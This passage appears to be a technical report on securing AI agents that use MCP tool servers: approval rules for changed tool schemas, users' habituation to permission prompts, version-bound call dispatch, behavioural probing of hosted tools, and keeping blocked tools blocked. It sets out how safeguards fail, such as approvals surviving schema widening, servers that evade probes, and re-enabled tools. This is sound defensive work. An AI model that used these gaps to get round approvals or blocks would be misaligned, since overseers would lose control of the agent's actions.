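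A comparison of consecutive releases found 1,197 changes to tools' input schemas. Of these, 580 were compatible, and 412 of those widened some part of the schema. A client with a compatibility rule would have accepted all 412 without asking the user.

| Rule | Questions, all 39 servers | Questions, ten average servers | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | about 514 | 0 |
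| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | about 307 | 0 |
| Ask when old calls break | 617 | about 158 | 412 |
| SchemaCaps | 645 | about 165 | 0 |

Under each of these rules, the client would also have asked about the 907 tools that providers added, which is roughly 233 questions for ten average servers. That brings the 21-month total for ten servers to about 747 questions with a full pin and 398 with SchemaCaps, or roughly 36 and 19 a month.

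SchemaCaps and the compatibility rule raise almost the same number of questions, but mostly about different changes. Of SchemaCaps' 645 questions, 412 concern compatible widenings, which never raise a question under the compatibility rule. SchemaCaps raises no question about many updates that break old calls without adding any power. An agent's developers still need to know about those updates, but don't need to review them for security.

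The saving over a full pin is less clear-cut. Of the 2,004 questions, 807 concerned only a changed description or title. If the company also wants someone to read new descriptions, that adds at least 807 questions to SchemaCaps' 645. The total is then about 1,450, or 72% of 2,004 instead of about a third.

Ameur and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, under which the client asks unless every call that the new schema accepts was already valid under the old one. It produced 693 questions, only 48 more than SchemaCaps, but silently accepted 22 changes that SchemaCaps would have stopped. SchemaCaps classified seven of these as widenings and couldn't classify the other 15. The simpler rule misses them because it doesn't account for what happens when a call leaves out an argument. It is still a reasonable starting point for a company that wants to write its own check.

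### Why ten real servers may differ from the average

The changes were very unevenly spread. Servers from other developers accounted for 1,110 of the 1,197 changed schemas, and the official servers for only 87. A full pin would have produced 109 questions across all the official servers. Ten servers that rarely change could therefore need far fewer reviews than the average suggests, while one that changes often could need more than those ten combined.

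The most worrying changes were even more concentrated. A program that looked for suspicious argument names flagged 84 of the compatible changes, all from six servers, and two of those servers accounted for 62. One, which controls mobile devices, added two arguments for local file paths to 37 tools at once. The other, which tracks software errors, added an address argument to 15 tools.

Ameur and colleagues checked the program's judgments by hand. Two of them labelled 176 arguments separately, and a third settled their 29 disagreements. They confirmed 66 of the 84 changes and found 10 that the program had missed, so at least 76 of the 580 compatible changes added or widened an authority-bearing argument. These arguments include a `webhookUrl` in Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, and a `target_project_id` in a GitLab server.

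Asking only about arguments with suspicious names would cut the client's questions from 645 to 413. But the program identified only about 60% of the authority-bearing arguments and missed names such as `saveScript`. It is better for an administrator to cut questions by reading about particular arguments and marking the harmless ones.

Ameur and colleagues also sampled only 657 of the 1,856 releases from the period, with at most 20 per server, so a company that installs every release could face more questions. They didn't test servers that run on a provider's machines, as the tracker's does, or measure how many of the 645 questions a user would consider unnecessary.

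### What clients do when an approved tool widens

Ameur and colleagues then examined how eight products behave when an approved tool widens. They built a server with a `read_file` tool that changed in the middle of a session. It dropped a restriction on which files it could read and gained a `webhookUrl` argument, while its name and description stayed the same. The server announced the change in the usual way. The results date from 30 September 2026:

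| Product | How they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MCP's TypeScript and Python kits | Ran both | The widened call went through |
| Vercel's AI SDK | Ran it | No warning by default; an optional check reports any change |
| VS Code's agent mode | Read its code | Approvals survive, because they are tied to an identifier derived from the tool's name |
| Claude Code | Read its documentation | It refreshes the list, and its rules match tool names |
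| Claude Desktop and Cursor | Read their documentation | Couldn't be determined |
| mcp-scan, a security scanner | Ran it | No warning, because it compared only descriptions |

None of the eight products was observed asking for new approval because a schema had widened, or documented as doing so. The evidence is weaker for the three that Ameur and colleagues judged only by their documentation, since the software may do more than the documentation describes.

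Vercel, which makes software for web developers, added an optional check for changed tool definitions to its AI SDK. A developer can store a fingerprint of each tool's description, schema and title, and later compare it with a new list of tools. The developer has to decide where to store the fingerprints and what the program should do if they differ. mcp-scan removed its own check in version 0.4.6.

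Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, points out that the protocol's change notice prompts a client to fetch the tool list again but not to seek approval again. A client can therefore follow the specification exactly and still apply an old approval to a new definition.

The survey didn't include ChatGPT, whose frozen snapshots of custom apps work much like a pin. For other clients, the company can do the comparison in a gateway. If an update is a compatible widening, the gateway may not have to suspend the tool. It could keep checking calls against the approved schema, so Ana's agent could still create issues but couldn't use the new `visibility` argument until someone had reviewed it.

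### How Chrome handles extension updates

Chrome has long had a rule of this kind for browser extensions, which also come from outside developers and update automatically. Chrome installs updates without asking the user unless a new version requires more permissions than the user has granted. In that case, it disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the new permissions and re-enable it.

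Chromium's *Extension Permissions* documentation explains that Chrome recognises an increase in an extension's permissions by comparing the warnings users see, not the raw permissions. Some permissions, such as storing data, are harmless enough to have no warning. Others are covered by a broader grant. For example, an extension that can read the browsing history can already learn the most visited sites, so Chrome doesn't ask about those separately. This reduces the number of questions, as a list of harmless arguments would for SchemaCaps.

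Chrome is more lenient than SchemaCaps about permissions that are removed and later return. If a user granted a permission in version 1, the developer removed it in version 2 and version 3 requires it again, Chrome doesn't prompt the user again, because it compares version 3's permissions with all those the user has granted and not revoked. SchemaCaps compares each version only with the last one it accepted, so the same sequence leads to a new prompt.

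Chrome's rule is also easier to enforce because Google defines the permissions and the browser can block an extension from using a feature it hasn't declared. MCP providers define their own arguments, and a client can't see what a server does with the value of `shell`. A visible widening of a tool's definition is therefore a less reliable sign of what the tool can do than a new permission is for a Chrome extension.

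The rule can cause developers to lose users. Maddock, in *losing 50000 chrome extension users*, describes adding a permission to get around Chrome's popup blocker. The purpose was harmless, but many users declined because the warning covered more than they wanted to accept. Maddock then made the permission optional, so that the extension would request it only when it needed the feature.

Such losses give developers a reason to request few permissions. MCP providers have no such reason as long as clients accept their updates without asking for approval. If clients did ask, a provider could follow Maddock's example and put a new capability in a separate tool, leaving the existing one unchanged. Companies could then keep using `execute_command` under the old approval and decide separately whether to approve a version that offers a choice of shell.

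### People approve most of what they are asked

Every rule except accepting all changes depends on someone reading the approval prompt. Recent evidence on whether people do is discouraging, although most of it concerns prompts for single actions rather than changed definitions.

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But when Anthropic tested 1,053 paid testers with one clearly dangerous command per session, only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

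Anthropic published these results to argue for auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands by having a model, rather than the user, review actions. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where they had little to lose. Both are reasons to treat 13.6% as a rough figure, but the decline over a session fits other findings.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher because respondents were describing their own habits.

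*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people who review code written by AI agents, found something similar. Among repeat reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. The rate barely changed for two other agents. The study warns against drawing causal conclusions.

Some approval prompts also don't give users enough information to decide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` allows any code in the script to run.

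*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that users who set standing rules blocked fewer of an agent's unrequested actions, by 20.1 percentage points, than users who decided on each action individually. The 113 participants, who had no software background, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. The standing rules covered spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and reduced the number of prompts from 18 to an average of 10.9.

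Part of the explanation is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went through. The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, so the study doesn't prove that fewer prompts do harm. But it suggests that setting a widened tool to "needs approval" is a poor substitute for reviewing the change, because Ana would then have to decide in the middle of her work.

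### Making reviews of changed definitions work

A review of a changed definition should work better than these prompts because it can go to an administrator instead of Ana, it can wait while the tool stays suspended, and it is needed much less often. Even a full pin on ten average servers would produce about 36 questions a month, fewer than some of Anthropic's testers saw in a single session.

People may also be more willing to object to larger decisions. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of them may have wanted a different plan, so the higher rate is weak evidence that they were paying more attention to security. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. No study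 has measured how well people review changes to tool definitions.

A client that asks about each changed tool may ask the user too many questions at once. When the mobile-automation server added the same two arguments to 37 tools, such a client would have shown nearly the same question 37 times. Ameur and colleagues expect that 645 questions would tempt people to approve without reading.

Grouping the questions by release would help under any rule. The pilot compared 565 pairs of successive releases, so reviewing each release once would mean at most 565 reviews for all 39 servers. An administrator with ten average servers would have at most about 145 reviews in 21 months, or seven a month, including those for added tools. Each review would take longer, but the administrator would read "37 tools now accept a local file path" only once and could take time to consider it.

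With so few reviews to do, the company can pin the tracker's whole definition, which is worth doing because the server holds customer data and its descriptions can redirect an agent. SchemaCaps or the simpler containment rule becomes more attractive with dozens of servers, or for servers that change often but mostly harmlessly. The company could then use either one to decide which changes suspend a tool immediately, and leave changed descriptions for a weekly review, but the agent would be reading those descriptions before anyone had approved them.

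### Showing the reviewer what the model reads

Even a careful administrator can approve the wrong tool definition if the approval screen shows different text from what the model receives. Rashidi notes that the Model Context Protocol does not require the two to match. A draft of the protocol's specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can see, but it does not prescribe an interface.

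The client or gateway should therefore build the screen and compute the digest from the same stored definition that it passes to the model. The screen should show the full text of the definition, including the descriptions of individual arguments, and mark what has changed.

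## Changes that the definition does not show

Suppose the tracker's provider rewrites the code behind `search_issues` so that the tool also returns private comments. The tool's name, description and input schema stay the same. When the company's program next fetches the tool list, it computes the same digest as before. Neither SchemaCaps nor any other comparison of definitions would detect the change, because the old and new definitions are identical.

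*MCP-38* lists two ways for an attacker to change a tool's behavior without changing its definition: adding a backdoor to the server's code, or adding malicious code to a library that the server uses. Honest developers also make changes that the definition doesn't show, usually to fix a bug.

A company that runs a server on its own machines can install one release and refuse updates, but it cannot do this with a hosted server. In the setup instructions published with version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server, the client connects to the hosted version through an address with no version number (GitHub, 2026). When GitHub merged several pull-request tools and shortened the default tool list, the changes went live on both the hosted and local servers (GitHub, 2025). Users of the local server could presumably have stayed on an older release.

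### One call with two effects

In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang ran successive releases of real MCP servers and gave them identical calls. For the GitHub and Azure cases, they recorded the requests the servers would have sent, so the tests created nothing in either service.

| Server | Call | Older release | Newer release | Did the definition change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
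| GitHub | Create a repository, with `private` left out | Public repository | Private repository | Yes |
| Microsoft Azure | Create a data store, with the network option left out | Public network access on | Public network access off | Yes |
| MCP's reference Git server | Compare versions, with a command option as the value | Writes a file | Refuses | No |
| DBHub, a database server | Change data in read-only mode | Changes the data | Refuses | No |

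In the first two cases, comparing definitions can reveal the change. The description of GitHub's `private` argument now includes "Defaults to true (private) when omitted", so a pin of the whole definition would detect the change. The change is dangerous when a model reads the new definition but its call reaches the old release. Following that definition, the model leaves out `private` to get a private repository, and the old code creates a public one.

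In the other two cases, nothing in the definition shows the change. The older Git server passed arguments directly to the `git` program, so a value such as `--output=` followed by a file path could overwrite that file, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025). The fix rejects values that start with a hyphen and checks that the rest refer to something in the repository. A company that only compares definitions wouldn't notice if someone later went back to the flawed release.

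Kim and Kang also found a case in which the release didn't matter. A model asked OpenClaw, an agent program, for its task list in an empty session. The connection then broke, and the client reconnected to a different session. The same call returned that session's task in all three runs.

### How a call reaches the wrong release

A tool can change while a call to it waits for approval. Kim and Kang tested this with an OpenAI model in Codex and a small tool whose recipient argument had a safe default. The model left the argument out. While the call waited for permission, the server changed the default and announced a new tool list. Codex kept the call as written, and all 12 calls held this way went to the new recipient. Ana could therefore approve the call shown on her screen and get an effect that nobody had described to her or to the model.

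Providers also run several copies of a server and don't update them all at once. Kim and Kang distributed calls at random among two old and two new copies of GitHub's server. Every call that was based on the new definition but reached an old copy resulted in a request for a public repository. In another test, an operator returned every copy to the old release while calls were waiting, and each of those calls also resulted in a request for a public repository.

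### Tying a call to the version it was written for

Kim and Kang's remedy, which they call formation-consistent dispatch, makes the release part of the call:

1. A gateway attaches a signed credential to each tool definition. The credential identifies the release that the definition describes.
2. The client stores the credential but doesn't show it to the model.
3. When the model writes a call, the client adds the credential from the exact definition that the model read.
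4. The gateway sends the call to that release if it is still running.
5. If the release has been retired, the gateway refuses the call, unless the client recorded an acceptable successor when the model wrote it.
6. A final check confirms the identity of the running program just before the effect.

To decide whether a successor is acceptable, the system checks the particular call instead of the whole release. For a call i and a successor e, the condition is:

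```
actual effects(e, i) ⊆ predicted effects(e, i) ⊆ approved effects(i)
```

The first inclusion depends on a person's review of the prediction method for that tool. A program verifies the second from the successor's source code. Suppose the approved effect is to create `project-x` as a private repository. If the call omits `private`, the old GitHub release would make the repository public, so the condition fails. If the call contains `private: true`, both releases satisfy the condition.

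In the main test, the model wrote calls for version 1.4 of GitHub's server. The operator then retired that version and left only 1.3. Kim and Kang compared four policies, with three calls of each kind:

| Policy | Completed calls with `private: true` | Completed calls without `private` | Public repositories requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the original release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
| Refuse every call to the other release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |
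| Allow every call to the other release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 |
| Check each call | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 |

The simplest policy was as safe as checking each call. Its only disadvantage was that the model had to write all six calls again and a person had to approve them again. That would be good enough for the tracker, where repeating a call takes Ana a few seconds. Checking each call matters for long jobs with many approved calls in progress.

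Someone also has to write and review a profile of each tool's code for the checking to work. Kim and Kang wrote four profiles and applied them to 32 releases. The profiles worked unchanged on 29, but the other three needed manual review because DBHub's developers had reorganized their code. Kim and Kang chose releases around known changes, so the ratio may be different for other servers.

On one machine, the delay is well under a millisecond. Across three cloud machines, a single call typically took 10 milliseconds longer. With 32 calls at once, the system handled 63% as many calls as an unprotected one. If the register of releases becomes unavailable, every call stops.

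A customer can't add this protection to a hosted server without the provider's help, because the provider has to identify its releases and run the final check just before a call takes effect. The method also assumes that whoever registers a release describes it honestly, and it protects only calls that were written before the tool changed. If the provider releases a harmful version and the model then writes a call for it, the call matches that version and passes the check.

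### Fingerprinting a tool by its answers

A company can test a hosted tool's behavior without access to its code. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, propose recording a tool's answers when the company approves it and asking the same questions later:

1. A program generates test calls, or probes, from the input schema. It uses extreme values, each option in a list, and calls with and without optional arguments.
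2. It sends them to the trusted tool and stores the answers, after removing details such as timestamps that change every time.
3. Later, it picks some of the probes in secret and sends them to the current tool.
4. It scores the difference between each new answer and the stored one from 0 to 1, and averages the scores.
5. It accepts the tool if the average is low enough.

In the version that checks a single tool, with m probes, the rule is:

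```
accept if  average difference ≤ s + √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )
```

Here s is how much the tool's answers differed between two passes at approval, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the square-root term adds 1.36 for one probe, 0.24 for 32 and 0.06 for 512. Since the average can't exceed 1, a check with one probe can never lead to a refusal.

Chen and colleagues recorded 59 read-only tools on 16 published servers and repeated the probes 11 times over 77 days. The recorded version of every server stayed the same. Seven tools nonetheless gave answers that differed by more than their usual variation:

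| Tools | What changed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Conditions, forecast and air quality | New weather data |
| A recommender for Amazon's cloud documentation | Its answers drifted until none of them matched, by day 55 | The online service that it queries |
| Three tools on two servers | The wording of error messages | A reinstallation that loaded a different version of a library |

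The last group shows that a local server's behavior can change even when its version is fixed. The servers' developers had specified a range of acceptable library versions, so installing the same release twice could produce different programs. None of the seven changes looks malicious, and the weather tools were working as intended. The census shows that answers change under a fixed version number, but it doesn't show that tools often become dangerous. Ten of the tools returned an error for every probe, so their stable answers reveal little about what they do.

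The researchers initially counted ten changes but traced three of them to their own setup. In one case, renaming a folder on the measuring machine had left a symbolic link, a pointer from one path to another, so a file server listed two permitted directories instead of one. The other two cases involved tools that had never returned a result because their sessions were dead, and only the error had changed.

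Chen and colleagues then applied an acceptance rule to the last set of answers, with up to 32 probes per tool. The rule required exact matches instead of scoring partial differences. It accepted 55 tools and refused four. Three of the refusals were for real changes, out of seven in total, and the fourth was a false alarm caused by a timeout in the test setup. Of the four real changes the rule accepted, three were in tools with a single probe, which it can't refuse, and the fourth was in a tool whose answers had always varied too much.

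### What probes can miss

In a separate test, an agent worked on 16 tasks using servers deliberately altered so that their tools sometimes returned wrong values. Without a check, wrong values reached the agent in 15 tasks. With a check that sent up to 512 probes before a tool was used, they reached it in nine. The check never refused an unaltered tool. The benchmark scored every task as a success in all these runs, so a company that monitored only task completion would not have noticed the wrong values.

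The remaining errors came from two tools. One calculated with a named table of numbers, but the probes used names that didn't exist, so the unaltered and altered versions both returned a message that the table couldn't be found. The other accepted such complicated input that the program could generate only seven different probes, none of which reached the altered part.

Probing also takes many calls. In the test with altered servers, the 512-probe check made about 126,000. A check that used 32 probes and required exact matches made only about 8,400 and left eight tasks affected, but it suits only tools that give the same answer every time. The tracker's `search_issues` returns something different whenever staff file a bug, so the company would have to probe a test project that nobody edits.

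Probing a tool that writes is riskier, since a probe of `delete_issue` deletes an issue. Chen and colleagues probed only read-only tools in their census. For tools that write, they recommend a test environment that can be reset or a trial mode that has no effects. In an experiment with a counter that rose with each call, the check couldn't recognize even the genuine tool in a shared session. It recognized the tool in all 30 trials when each series of probes had a fresh copy, but a hosted issue tracker may not offer one.

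A server could also answer probes correctly and misbehave otherwise. If it gives the right answer to a fraction ρ of possible inputs, chosen in advance, the chance that at least one of m secret probes reaches an altered input is:

```
1 - ρ^m
```

With ρ at 90% and 32 probes, that chance is 97%. But it falls to zero if the server can recognize the probes, and each check reveals more of them. A check can also miss a change even when a probe reaches an altered input. In a further study, Chen and colleagues altered about one input in 20. The original rule still accepted 14 of 22 local tools after 512 probes because the average difference stayed below the threshold. They later added stricter rules that caught these changes, but the version that scores partial differences also rejected every legitimate update tested that changed an answer. No rule based on answers can detect a server that returns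 the right result while secretly sending a copy of the data elsewhere.

*MCPShield* (2026) describes a system that instead compares summaries of the agent's earlier and recent calls. A language model scores the drift from 1 to 5 and gives high scores only for behavior that contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects. This avoids test calls to tools that write data, but the evidence comes from calls that have already run.

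### Limits that don't depend on detecting the change

The easiest protection against a changed default is to set the value explicitly. In Kim and Kang's tests, a call with `private: true` requested a private repository from both GitHub releases. A gateway can enforce this by refusing `create_repository` calls that don't contain that value. It should also require `organization`, because GitHub's server creates the repository in the user's personal account if the call omits it.

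Explicit arguments help only if the server applies them. The older Azure release hard-coded public network access and had no option to change it, so a request to switch it off would have had no effect.

A setting in the service behind the MCP server can still apply after such a change. Since at least December 2019, organizations on GitHub have been able to control whether members may create public repositories, according to GitHub's *API changes to support internal repository visibility* (2019). A credential with narrow rights can also limit what a tool does. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-48774* describes a supposedly read-only database tool that accepted a request if it began like a harmless query and contained nothing on a list of forbidden commands. The list was incomplete, so a caller could add a command to rename a table after a harmless query, and the database ran both. Only the database account's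 rights limited the damage, so a read-only account would have prevented the renaming.

For `create_repository`, the limits compare as follows:

| Limit | Server uses an old public default | Server ignores the `private` argument |
|---|---|---|
| The call contains `private: true` | The repository is private | The repository may be public |
| The organization forbids public repositories | GitHub refuses | GitHub refuses, except in a personal account |
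| The credential can't create repositories | GitHub refuses | GitHub refuses |

The last two limits are strongest when one company writes the MCP server and another enforces the account's rights. The tracker's provider does both, so a read-only account protects against mistakes in its MCP server but not against the provider itself. The provider already holds the company's issues, so the agent exposes more only when it sends information from elsewhere, such as an email that it copies into a search. The company can limit this by checking the arguments before they leave its own gateway.

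## Keeping disabled tools disabled

The company has blocked `export_project` for every agent and wants the block to remain in place through updates to the tracker, the agents and its own staff directory. This requires persistence, meaning that a tool blocked for a user and an application stays blocked until someone with the authority to lift the block does so.

```
if    permission(user, application, tool) = blocked at time t1
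and   nobody with authority lifts the block between t1 and t2
then  permission(user, application, tool) = blocked at time t2
```

A change should count as lifting a block only if the person making it has the authority to lift that particular block and can see that the change will do so. For example, a manager who adds Ana to a group so that she can search the web may do so, but hasn't decided anything about exporting projects. A provider's update never counts as lifting a block.

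### Settings that came back

Users of the coding tool Cursor have repeatedly found that MCP servers they had switched off were on again. In *MCP Tools Being Re-enabled*, a user of version 1.4.5 linked the problem to changing projects, restarting the computer and upgrading Cursor. The user usually noticed only when the agent started acting strangely because the extra tools had pushed it over a limit of 40.

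Cursor's staff explained the cause in *Disabled MCP Servers become enabled after each restart*, a thread about a build from October 2025. Cursor stored the setting separately for each workspace, and a window without a project started with every server on. Staff called this "working as designed" but agreed that it caused real annoyance. In *Can't disable MCP globally*, a user of an earlier version reported that MCP turned back on after they deleted a project folder and created a new one with the same name.

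The software saved the setting, but under an identifier that covered less than the user intended, and it treated the setting as "on" in any workspace without a record. Staff suggested listing the wanted servers in a configuration file for each project. In *agent*, a code change to the Zed editor, Fenner and Leal stored each server's state in the user's settings so that it would persist.

The agent program OpenClaw had a different fault, which its developers had to fix twice in March 2026. An extension for the messaging service Tlon keeps lists of who may send the agent direct messages or invite it to groups. When an administrator emptied a list to shut everyone out, OpenClaw treated it as missing and restored the earlier entries, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-35649*. Version 2026.3.22 fixed this by storing the new list even when it is empty. The code that migrates settings at startup had the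 same fault, so until version 2026.3.31 a restart could still bring back the old values from a configuration file, as OSV's *GHSA-3pm9-5j7m-59vc* (2026) describes.

Those lists controlled who could contact the agent, not which tools it could call, but a list of tools can fail in the same way. The second fix shows that correcting one piece of code doesn't correct the others that read the same setting. Storing the word "blocked" is safer than relying on every program to interpret an empty list correctly.

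OpenClaw also had a fault that could leave tools available even though the administrator's policy denied them. It filtered its core tools by that policy, then added tools from bundled MCP servers without filtering them. Version 2026.4.20 applies the policy to the bundled tools before adding them, according to OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026).

### Events that can undo a block

At least eight kinds of event can unblock a tool without anyone deciding to:

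| Event | How the block can disappear | What preserves it |
|---|---|---|
| The client fetches the tool list again | A program rebuilds the settings from the new list | Permission records stored apart from the tool list |
| The provider renames the tool | The record matches only the old name | The company's own identifier, and refusal of unknown names |
| The tool disappears and returns | Someone deletes the unused record | A block record that outlives the tool |
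| The client reconnects | The new session starts without the policy | A check of every call |
| The user gets another role | The new role grants the tool | An organisation ceiling |
| A directory sync changes the user's role | The role with the block stops applying | An organisation ceiling |
| The product moves to a new permission system | The conversion drops or misreads the block | A comparison of permissions before and after |
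| The policy service fails | The software falls back to a permissive default | Refusal until the policy is readable |

### Records that outlive the tool

The block on `export_project` has to stay in the company's records even while the tracker doesn't offer the tool. The original record needs a few more fields for this:

```json
{
  "subject": { "organisation": "example" },
  "object": {
    "server":  "tracker.example.com",
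    "tool_id": "tracker-06",
    "names":   ["export_project"]
  },
  "value":       "blocked",
  "last_listed": "2027-02-28",
  "may_lift":    ["security", "tracker_owner"],
  "set_by":      "j.ortiz",
  "set_at":      "2026-12-01T09:34:00Z",
  "reason":      "Not reviewed yet; one call can copy out customer complaints"
}
```

The company assigns `tool_id` because MCP gives tools no permanent identifier. If the provider renames `delete_issue` to `remove_issue`, an administrator adds the new name to the tool's record so that the block covers both names. Until then, the system has to refuse `remove_issue` as an unreviewed tool. Anyone tidying the database can see from the `last_listed` date that the tool is absent and could return. A script that refreshes the tool list may update that date but must not delete the record.

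The block must also override any grant. In LiteLLM's gateway, an administrator can give a server both an allowlist and a denylist, but the allowlist takes priority. If a colleague later adds every tool to the allowlist, the denylist entry for `export_project` would presumably stop working. LiteLLM's `no-mcp-servers` marker is stronger, because a key with it can't access any servers, even if its team or access groups gain some.

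LiteLLM can also pin a server's whole tool list. The gateway then hides any tool the provider adds, rejects calls to it with status 403, and alerts an administrator once for each new difference. However, a pin also preserves approvals. If an approved tool disappears and returns, the gateway would presumably offer it again under the old description, even if the provider has changed its code.

### Roles, directory syncs and migrations in Claude

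Claude's roles are additive, so a tool blocked in one role becomes available if the user gets another role that grants it. The block on `export_project` therefore belongs in the organisation's policy, which no role can override.

A directory sync can stop a role's block from applying to someone without anyone editing the role. Suppose an administrator has set Ben, the contractor, to "Custom" and blocked `create_issue` in his only role. The company then turns on group mappings, which let its staff directory determine each member's role. At the next full sync, Ben gets the role the directory assigns him, unless one of his directory groups is mapped to "Custom" (Anthropic, 3 December 2026). If he becomes a "User", only the organisation's policy limits his connector tools, so he may be able to create issues.

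Anthropic's introduction of connector permissions shows how a migration can preserve blocks. Setting every existing role to "Always allow" looks like a mass unblocking, but the organisation's policy stays the same and still sets the limit:

```
min(organisation's policy, always allow) = organisation's policy
```

Tools that the policy blocked before the change stay blocked. The policy also starts to apply in Claude Code, where it can remove access but can't add any (Anthropic, 7 November 2026).

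Reversing a migration is riskier. If a new role structure is wrong, Anthropic's rollback plan is to turn off the features enabled for the migration and return the affected members to their earlier built-in roles. Their old permissions come back immediately, and their custom roles stop applying, along with any blocks administrators have added to those roles since the migration. Before rolling back, administrators should copy the important blocks into the organisation's policy, even though that temporarily blocks the tools for everyone.

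### When the policy is missing or out of date

Anthropic's rule for connector permissions is that access "fails toward denying, never toward granting". If Claude can't load a member's permissions, it shows a banner with an option to retry, and blocked tools don't reach the connected service in the meantime.

Visual Studio Code, Microsoft's code editor, has a milder fallback for one of its settings. An organisation can set a default for how much the editor's Copilot agent may do without asking. If that default isn't available, new sessions use manual permissions, which follow the user's own approval settings, according to the editor's *Manage approvals and permissions*. Falling back to prompts is reasonable for a setting that only controls prompts, but it wouldn't be enough for one that blocks a tool.

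A gateway could keep a copy of the last policy it read, so that a brief outage doesn't stop all work. The gateway would still enforce the blocks in that copy but would miss any added later, so the copy's maximum age is the longest a new block can be delayed during an outage.

New blocks take time to apply even when everything works. In Claude, a role change can take up to 15 minutes, and members may have to refresh their browsers. If an administrator blocks `create_issue` at 10:00 because the assistant is filing useless issues, it could keep filing them until 10:15. When that is too long, the company should also revoke the assistant's credential at the tracker, and can then issue a narrower one so that the restriction no longer depends on Claude alone.

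Revocation also needs testing. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45005* (2026), when an administrator replaced the secret for a webhook (an address that other programs call to start a task), OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.23 kept accepting the old secret until someone restarted the gateway or the plugin.

### Checking the call instead of the list

A client can keep an old tool list for much longer than 15 minutes. Slack's assistant, Slackbot, can keep one for up to 24 hours, according to Zapier's *Tools missing in client*. Zapier gives this as a reason a new tool may not appear, but an old list can also include a tool that the company has since blocked. Switching a server off in the client may not close every connection. In *MCP server regression*, a user of Cursor 3.12.17 counted 94 and 97 live connections to two servers after 12 hours, and disabling a server closed only one connection.

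The gateway or server therefore has to check the current policy for every call. Before version 3.6.0, mcp-server-kubernetes, which lets agents manage groups of machines, hid disabled tools from its list but still ran them when agents called them. OSV's *CVE-2026-46519* (2026) rates this flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity.

The check also has to happen just before the call takes effect. OpenClaw used to queue some actions and deliver them later without checking them again, so an action could go ahead even after an administrator had tightened the permissions. Version 2026.3.22 fixed this, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wj55-88gf-x564* (2026). The denylist also has to apply to new sessions. GitLab's *GHSA-qh2f-99mv-mrcf* (2026) reports that a session in one of OpenClaw's bundled MCP components could start without its denylist.

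### The decision procedure

The company's gateway could combine these mechanisms as follows:

```
decide(user, application, server, name, arguments):

  policy = complete current policy, or a copy younger than MAX_AGE
  if there is none:
      refuse("policy unavailable")

  tool = company's record for this server and name
  if there is none:
      refuse("tool not reviewed")

  if a block covers (user, application, tool)
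  and no unexpired emergency exception does:
      refuse("blocked", block's reason)

  if the definition differs from the approved one:
      refuse("definition changed")

  # for grants, a missing value counts as blocked
  granted = min(most permissive value in the user's roles,
                value for the application)

  # for limits, a missing value means no limit
  limit = min(organisation's ceiling, user's own choice)

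  value = min(granted, limit)
  if value is blocked:
      refuse("not granted")
  if the arguments break a rule:
      refuse("argument not allowed")

  if value is "needs approval":
      ask the user
      if the user declines or doesn't answer:
          refuse("not approved")
      if the policy or definition has changed since the question:
          start again

  send the call
```

The gateway should use a policy only if it has loaded all of it, because it would otherwise treat a missing ceiling as no limit. If it can load the roles but not the organisation's settings, it should treat the whole policy as unavailable.

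If `export_project` disappears and later returns, the gateway finds the block in the tool's old record and refuses the call. A call to `remove_issue` fails at an earlier check if nobody has reviewed that name. If Ana asks the support assistant to update an issue, no block covers the tool, and her Engineering role grants it with approval. But the assistant has no grant for the tool, so `granted` is "blocked".

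The system compares tool definitions using the company's chosen rule for when to ask for permission again. An emergency exception lifts only the explicit block, so the other checks still apply.

### Narrow automatically, ask before widening

The procedure protects a block only while the block stays in the policy, and scripts and sync jobs can change the policy too. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces a useful rule for such changes. The system restricts an agent's tool calls separately for each task. A policy contains rules that allow or forbid calls to a named tool, depending on the arguments. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls first, and it refuses any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more.

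Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed new policy:

```
narrowing:   A(P′) ⊆ A(P)      apply automatically
expansion:   otherwise         ask for approval
```

An update that removes nine permissions and adds one counts as an expansion. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas can be true, compares the old and new permissions, so the result doesn't depend on the language model's judgment.

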